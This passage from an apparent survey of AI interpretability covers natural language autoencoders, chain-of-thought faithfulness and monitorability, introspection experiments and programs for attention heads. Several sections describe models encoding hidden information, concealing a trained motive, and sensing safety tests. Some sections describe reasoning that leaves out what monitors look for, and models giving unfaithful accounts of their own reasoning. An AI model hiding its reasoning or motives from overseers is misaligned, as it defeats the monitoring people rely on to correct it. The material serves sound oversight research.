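where $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1 and $z$ is a description sampled from the verbaliser. To track progress, the researchers compare this loss with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}$, the loss of a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} - \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}}.$$

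This fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect reconstruction, and 0 for a reconstructor that does no better than the average.

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The data are texts cut off at random points, each paired with the activation at its last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and writes a guess at which features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guess. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

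After that, the two models train together, without Claude's guesses. At each step, the verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce its error in reconstructing the activations from those descriptions, which is ordinary supervised learning. The verbaliser affects this error only through the words it samples, so it can't learn in the same way and instead uses reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style it learned in the warm start.

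For three Claude models, this raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of questions about the text, accuracy with the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%. The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and a trained NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

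### Checking for hidden codes

The loss rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not a person could understand it. The two models could in principle develop a private code, for instance by carrying information in word order or odd phrasing. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained codes by rewriting them before giving them to the reconstructor. If the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, a paraphrase should work about as well as the original. Paraphrasing, shuffling the paragraphs and translating into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Two other rewrites lowered it a lot, but one removed contradictions and the other shortened the text to two or three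 sentences, so both removed information.

This is fairly good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against codes that survive translation, such as consistently naming the wrong king to indicate a particular kind of history text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited the reconstruction test in small-scale experiments and found that models can pass it with private codes, or by conveying only the gist.

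### Russian replies and edited rhymes

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

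The model seemed to persistently represent the user's first language as something other than English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

The NLA may not have been necessary for this discovery. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. Faulty data of this kind was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. The same was true of three other cases where the NLA had suggested a cause. The NLA did add evidence that a guess from the description could not, namely that the language was represented so early.

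To find out whether the descriptions refer to something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" throughout. They ran the reconstructor on both versions, took the difference $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$, and added it to the model's activation at that one token:

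$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

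A vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contain a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for an odd number. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference between the resulting vectors. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random vector had a smaller effect.

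Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalised. That would show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation holds a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer. The experiment seems to support only the weaker reading. Small changes to the prompt also alter the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

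### Suspected tests and a hidden motive

Anthropic mainly uses NLAs to find what a model represents but doesn't include in its output. One of Anthropic's safety tests gives Claude the means to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its output didn't mention that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

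Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this more systematically by taking descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagging the response if any description referred to a test. This flagged 16% of responses on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations. The model never voiced any suspicion in the destructive-actions test.

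No one can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changes when it should. Steering the model towards or away from representations of being tested raised or lowered the measured rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same. But on the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model's own words did, and even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of testing did not reflect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

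Šekrst and Geld object that all these checks would give the same results if the activations only recorded that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. The objection is hard to dismiss because rewriting a prompt to be more realistic changes both how it looks and whatever the model infers from it. A better check would need prompts that look artificial but give the model good evidence that they are real, or the reverse.

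The auditing experiment has a known right answer because researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and it learned to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason. An auditing agent, also an AI, had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviours. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

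The NLA's training data did not include the invented documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the model that had read them, so it may have been drawing partly on its own memory of the study. This hardly matters to an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the verbaliser reads activations accurately. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they did well without an NLA, and adding one gave no further benefit.

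The tools have done worse at explaining behaviour that nobody planted. In the study that tested guesses about the Russian replies, Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and looked for their causes by editing prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters `max` and `min` were renamed `a` and `b`. Another model then read the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Giving this model an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE features did not improve its predictions.

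The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted motive is easier to find because it shows up as an out-of-place topic. In ordinary cases the cause is already visible in the prompt, and only its connection to the behaviour remains to be found. An activation may not contain that connection, in which case finding it would take a method that traces computation, such as an attribution graph.

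### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. The description of the carrot poem, for instance, quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims about the input text and check each one. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. Given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

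Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to recurring claims, checking claims against the text where possible, and confirming any conclusion by another method. Their accuracy figures cover only claims about the text. Nobody knows how accurate the descriptions are about what the model is thinking, which is what auditors care about.

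Reconstruction offers some protection, because deleting a true claim from a description raised the error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject raised it more than deleting an unrelated false one, and both patterns were noisy. Šekrst and Geld think we should expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness instead of truth. They imagine describing an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstruction. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

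Accuracy is considerably lower for smaller models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models and found that between 76% and 93% of their claims either contradicted the input text or had no support in it. These figures may somewhat overstate the errors, because a correct claim about what the model expects next could count as unsupported.

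The same descriptions were still informative enough that a model given nothing else could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently get most details wrong and still indicate which text it came from.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

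### Training an NLA on false descriptions

If the reward for reconstruction pushed descriptions towards the truth, an NLA that began with false descriptions should gradually correct them. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in a 2026 study that Lek and colleagues cite. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, with Anthropic's code. One had a normal warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to write only false statements about each text. For a notice about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

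After the warm start, the NLA with false descriptions had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the control. After reinforcement learning, the two were almost level, at 0.68 and 0.70. But only 0.7% of the claims in the first NLA's descriptions were plausible, which in this study means true of the text. Training had raised that share from 0.08%, while in the control it had lowered it from 21% to 7.6%.

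A high FVE is therefore no evidence that an NLA's claims are true. The result also shows that Claude's first guesses have a lasting influence on what the verbaliser writes, but this influence has limits. In a separate run, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text can help the reconstructor, and training does not push the verbaliser to drop them.

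The experiment does not show that false statements alone can carry all the information. Even when told to confabulate, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and what it invented tended to stay close to the text's subject. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each guess, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few accurate words may account for most of the reconstruction, while the rest of the description contributes little. Alternatively, the reconstructor might have learned which kinds of falsehood go with which kinds of text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

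The percentages also don't carry over to Anthropic's larger NLAs. Zhang and Turner used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the configuration they started from. Their control had a higher FVE than the Opus 4.6 NLA but was far less accurate. Nobody has reported starting an NLA for a frontier model on false descriptions, so we don't know whether more training would correct a stronger verbaliser. But the loss is the same at any model size, and it has no term for whether the descriptions are true.

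Some researchers have tried changing the loss. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward can give no credit for useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the description earns no reward. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the blur. If the blurred copy could be either up or right, "horizontal" tells the reconstructor that the activation points right.

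Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those of ordinary NLAs for the same models. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, but such claims were still the majority.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* instead trains the target model itself, so that a simple probe can read chosen content from its activations. An auditor can then check a description against the probe. In a small test environment, this training increased a probe-based auditor's coverage of the chosen content from 37% to 100%. The method requires someone to decide in advance which content should be readable, so it loses the main advantage of NLAs, which can describe things nobody thought to ask about.

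## Explanations that models give of themselves

Users can ask a language model to explain its own behaviour without access to its activations or the second model that is often trained to read them. Language models readily produce such explanations, but the explanations are also generated text and can be plausible without being faithful.

Models can explain themselves in three ways. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. It may give a reason afterwards, when asked. It may also report on its internal state, such as whether it is guessing. Of the three, a chain of thought is the most likely to be part of the computation that produces the answer, because the model can use it when generating every later token. A reason given afterwards comes too late to affect the answer. The model's attention heads can still access the activations that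 led to the answer, but nothing ensures that the model uses them when it writes the reason.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

### Hints, edits and predictions

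In the best-known test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with an added hint such as "Hint: B". If the model switches its answer to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of switched answers for which the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

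One reply is that models can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but will have to reveal more on tasks they can't do without written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes asking why a model gave an answer from asking what steps it took. The reply is more convincing about the steps than about the reasons, because a model might need to write out a long calculation and still not mention the hint that made it prefer one result.

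Another test is to edit the model's written reasoning. Suppose pens cost £2 for three, and a model working out the price of 12 pens writes "12 pens is 4 groups". Researchers change the 4 to a 5 and let the model continue. If it now answers £10, the answer depends on the text. If it still answers £8, it may have ignored the text or noticed the error and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 and found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Even strong dependence would not show that the text is complete, because a hint the model doesn't mention could have influenced what it wrote.

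The remaining test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do. If a model advises against a flight because the layover is under an hour, a reader would expect it to recommend the same flight with a three-hour layover. Researchers put the changed question to the model and count how often readers predict its answer correctly. They must compare this score with that of readers who never saw the explanation, because many answers are easy to guess. The test works for reasons given afterwards as well as for written reasoning, but a false account of the mechanism can pass if it predicts the same answers as the true one. For example, Claude's false account of adding by carrying the 1 correctly predicts its answer to every sum it gets right.

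### Less of the reasoning is written down

These tests matter for safety because developers use written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommended the practice but warned that it might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning works better than monitoring its actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

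Newer results are less encouraging. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), draws a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of several models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they expected.

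One of those properties is models' need to write their reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

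The cause seems to be largely whatever makes models better in general. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, which limits how many steps it can take before it must write something down and read it back. A model that gets more done in each pass needs to write less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning reason better without writing. Perplexity is $e^{CE}$, where $CE$ is the average prediction loss, so lower perplexity means better text prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are related in this way.

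Some architectural changes have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies. Written reasoning could become a worse explanation even if every sentence in it were true, because it would describe a smaller part of the computation.

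### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't describe their computations accurately by default, perhaps they can learn to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a study first released in November 2025, used interpretability tools to produce the right answers for such training. They asked three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given SAE feature? The answers came from Neuronpedia, a public library of automatically written feature labels.
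- How does the model's prediction change after a given patch? For example, the researchers moved activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" and recorded the new prediction.
- Would the model's answer to a multiple-choice question change if someone removed the hint? The researchers removed it and checked.

If $T(q)$ is the tool's answer to question $q$, training minimises

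$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(T(q) \mid q)\big],$$

which rewards the explainer for giving the same answer as the tool. The model being explained stays fixed, and a copy of it learns to do the explaining. For questions about features and patches, the copy receives the relevant vector in place of a token, much as an activation oracle does. Li and colleagues compared these copies with explainers trained from a different model of about the same size.

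| Question | Model explained | Copy of itself | Different model | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels (similarity score out of 100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Patching (exact matches) | Qwen3 8B | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Removing a hint (exact matches) | Qwen3 8B | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Training made a large difference. Before training, Qwen3 8B predicted that the hint mattered for only 8.6% of questions, but the hint changed the answer on about half. Copies also learned from less data. With 0.8% of the features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for labels, while Qwen reached only 35% of its final score.

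The copies' advantage seems to come from how similar their activations are to the target's, since a copy is the most similar model available. Li and colleagues instead attribute it to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative, described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as the copy did, and so did the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 when its training began with a map that aligned the two models' activations.

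The hint result may not require access to the model's internals. The explainer is given the whole question, so it could compare the answers it would give with and without the hint. A copy of the model being explained would naturally do this better than a different model. That makes the copy a useful predictor, but the result doesn't show that it can detect how the hint acts inside the network.

Flawed labels limit what an explainer can learn from training. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that had scored zero and found that only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. In about 44%, the label was wrong or vague. Some of the explainer's descriptions were better than the labels, which suggests that it did more than learn to reproduce the labels' errors, but the training loss penalises these improvements.

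### Injected concepts

A model's report on its internal state is hard to check because nobody knows what the right report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this in experiments first published in 2025 by putting a known concept into the model's activations. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activation $h_w$ just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted $\bar h$, the average for other words. The injection then adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream at one layer:

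$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,(h_w - \bar h).$$

The prompt explains that a researcher may inject thoughts and asks the model whether it detects one. To succeed, the model must report an injection and name the concept, and it must notice the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, it might just infer from its own output that something was pushing it towards that concept.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. When the injection was weak, it usually failed to detect it. Sometimes it denied an injection but was clearly influenced by it, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean". With strong injections, the concept dominated its output or the text was garbled. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported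 one.

An injected vector might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. In another experiment, Lindsey made the model's reply an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to write that. The model answered that the word was an accident, but when Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations before the reply, it answered that the word was intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations, and not only the text, to answer.

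A later paper, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), points out that a model could succeed by noticing that something is unusual, without knowing that the oddity is in its activations. The researchers added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections. Even when offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, both models failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models this way, and they might do better.

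Passing this stricter test would not establish that a report is introspective either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. The rule would detect injections reliably without representing the model's own state. Lindsey also wants evidence of such a representation before calling a report introspective, and acknowledges that the experiments provide it only indirectly.

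A model can also detect an injected concept without correctly identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model detected many injections and gave no false alarms in 80 control trials, but often named the wrong concept. At some layers, an injection also made a model more likely to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, so the researchers avoided those layers in later experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that a linear function of the injected vector accounts for 44% of the variation in how often the model detects them. The model evidently notices some directions much more easily than others, which a general sensitivity to unusual activations would explain at least as well as self-knowledge would.

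### What training rewards

Ordinary training does little to make self-explanations true. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that badly specified rewards make written reasoning less informative. It also lists other pressures, such as training against a monitor, which can lead a model to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Their measure is mutual information. For reasoning $C$ and output $Y$, this is

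$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If a model answers yes or no equally often, and its reasoning always reveals which answer is coming, the mutual information is one bit, the most possible. The training made written reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. But "the contract is unsigned, so no" earns the full bit whether or not the missing signature had anything to do with the answer.

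Each of these training signals rewards something easier to measure than truth. Li and colleagues reward agreement with a tool, Bakker and Anwar reward information about the output, and natural language autoencoders are rewarded for reconstruction. No training signal yet rewards a model for telling the truth about its internal computation in general. That would require a way to check any claim about the computation. Researchers can check answers to narrow questions, such as what happens after a particular patch. For a question like "why did you choose this answer?", the available evidence often fits several explanations, and a model could learn to give whichever one its graders prefer.

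## Explaining components by programs

A program that imitates part of a model specifies details that a verbal description leaves open, such as exactly how strongly an attention head attends to each token. A single run can therefore show that the program is wrong, and researchers can replace the real component with the program to see whether the model still works.

### A programming language for transformers

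Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every RASP program works on sequences of the same length as the input. Some operations change each position separately, as an MLP does. Moving information between positions, as an attention head does, takes two steps: `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that match, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. A previous-token head takes two lines:

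```
prev = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
out  = aggregate(prev, tokens)
```

On the input "cat" this outputs 0, c, a, with 0 in the first position because nothing comes before the "c". Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the matches. Applied to `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, it gives the number of times each letter occurs, so "hello" becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

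*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A `select` becomes the matrices that determine which positions a head attends to, and an `aggregate` becomes those that determine what it moves from them. The compiler also gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. Compiled models are useful test beds because their mechanism is known, but they are much tidier than trained models.

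That tidiness makes it easier to recover a program from compiled weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model on pairs of compiled weights and source code. Given new compiled weights, the model reproduced the original program exactly in over 30% of cases, and in over 70% it wrote a program that does the same thing.

Another approach is to restrict a transformer during training so that it always corresponds to a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), the residual stream consists of separate named variables. The basic kind of attention head reads one variable for its queries and one for its keys, and attends to exactly one token. Training starts with a mixture of the options for each choice, such as which variable a head reads, and gradually sharpens it until one option remains. A fixed procedure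 then converts the trained network into Python that computes the same function.

The sharpening can greatly reduce accuracy. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such a model to add numbers. At one point in training, while the model was still mixing options, it got 90.5% of sums right, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.2% right.

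In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs from small recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and update a hidden state. Their system, MIPS, looks for a regular grid in the hidden state's values. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can be written as $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then searches for the simplest formula that updates $k$. It solved 32 of 62 tasks on lists of bits and integers, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, could not solve by writing code from examples. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) got comparable results with a specially built transformer, which can also handle tasks whose intermediate values are not whole numbers.

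### Decompiling trained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers trained in the ordinary way. It proves that any transformer built like GPT-2 can be rewritten exactly as a program in a variant of RASP, provided that linear operations can replace its rescaling steps. The exact program is useless to a reader because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the program has 16,201,616 lines.

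The researchers therefore prune it by removing parts that barely affect the output and replacing learned matrices with simple rules such as "same token" or "previous position". This shortened the most-frequent-letter program to three lines. For a model that copies a string of distinct tokens, the method produced an induction circuit, although it was not set up to search for one.

The method works mainly on models that have learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Models for 22 of their tasks generalised to the longer inputs, and the method produced a short program for 17 of them. It failed on all six tasks where the models did not generalise. The researchers suggest that those models may not contain a short program.

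A program counts as successful here even if it disagrees with the model on up to 10% of randomly sampled inputs. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, though they think it might contain small ones, such as induction circuits.

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could do some of this work. Researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave such a network to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each for an equivalent Python program. They let the models analyse the weights but told them not to run the network. Each model finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the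 network in all 49,189 game states tested. The code also showed that the network ignores the bricks and only predicts where the ball will land.

Astra had in effect compiled a program into that network, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Networks trained on new games were much harder to read. From the weights of one that plays Whac-A-Mole, Astra worked out where the nine holes are but wrongly inferred that the player hits a mole by stepping on it. The player has to choose the "do nothing" action. Programs are easiest to recover from networks that someone built out of programs or forced to resemble them. Language models are not made in either way, so researchers have had to settle for approximating one component at a time.

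### Programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues did this for every attention head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3B, 1,664 in total. They ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded each head's attention weights. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the largest weights on several sentences and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the full table of weights from the text alone. The function could use standard libraries for tasks such as parsing grammar.

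They scored each program against the real weights, showed Claude the sentences on which the program had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. They added the better of the two versions to a library. Building the library took fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150.

The score measures the overlap between the real table $A$ and the program's table $\hat A$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}.$$

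Suppose a head mostly attends to the previous token, and the program says that it always does. On a text of three tokens, the two tables might be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smaller entries from each pair add up to $1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5$, and the larger ones add up to $1 + 1.2 + 1.3 = 3.5$. The overlap is $2.5/3.5$, or about 71%.

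The overlap score understates how well the program fits. Every row of both tables sums to 1, so for $n$ tokens the smaller and larger entries together add up to $2n$. If the smaller ones add up to $m$, the overlap is $m/(2n-m)$, while the share of the weight that the program puts in the right place is $m/n$. In the example, this share is $2.5/3$, or 83%. An overlap of 69% corresponds to a share of about 82%.

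After building the library, Hayes and colleagues scored each head against the programs written for the other heads in its model. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for another head. The paper gives two sets of averages for the best programs.

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
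| GPT-2 small | 144 | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 28% | 67% | 74% |
| Llama 3B | 672 | not given | not given | 79% |

The appendix's lower figures are probably safer, because only they fit the main text's statement that choosing the best program added 15 and 39 percentage points. With either set of figures, the best programs did far better than random or uniform attention. They fitted BERT worst, perhaps because its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

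A program can describe a head correctly even if it was written for a different head, but the low scores in the third column suggest that Claude often failed to work out a head's pattern from the examples it saw. Choosing the best of several hundred programs also inflates the score unless the final test uses texts that played no part in the choice. A program that fits many heads is likely to be generic. In Llama 3B, a small number of recurring programs dominate nearly all layers, and many of the heads they cover mostly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else.

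A program can get a high overlap score without capturing this occasional behaviour. Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, for example, attends to the start marker except just after an apostrophe. On a text of 100 tokens with two apostrophes, a program that always chooses the start marker is right on 98 rows, so its overlap is $98/102$, or 96%. It would rank among the best programs in the library even though it omits the response to apostrophes that distinguishes the head.

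### Replacing the heads

Hayes and colleagues therefore also tested the programs inside the models by replacing each head's attention weights with its program's table, a kind of interchange intervention. They started with the heads whose programs had the highest overlap and worked down. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.15 in prediction loss.

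They also tried six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning, and found no significant drop in accuracy when they replaced up to 30–40% of heads. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But each test had only 200 questions, so chance alone can easily move a score by three or four percentage points.

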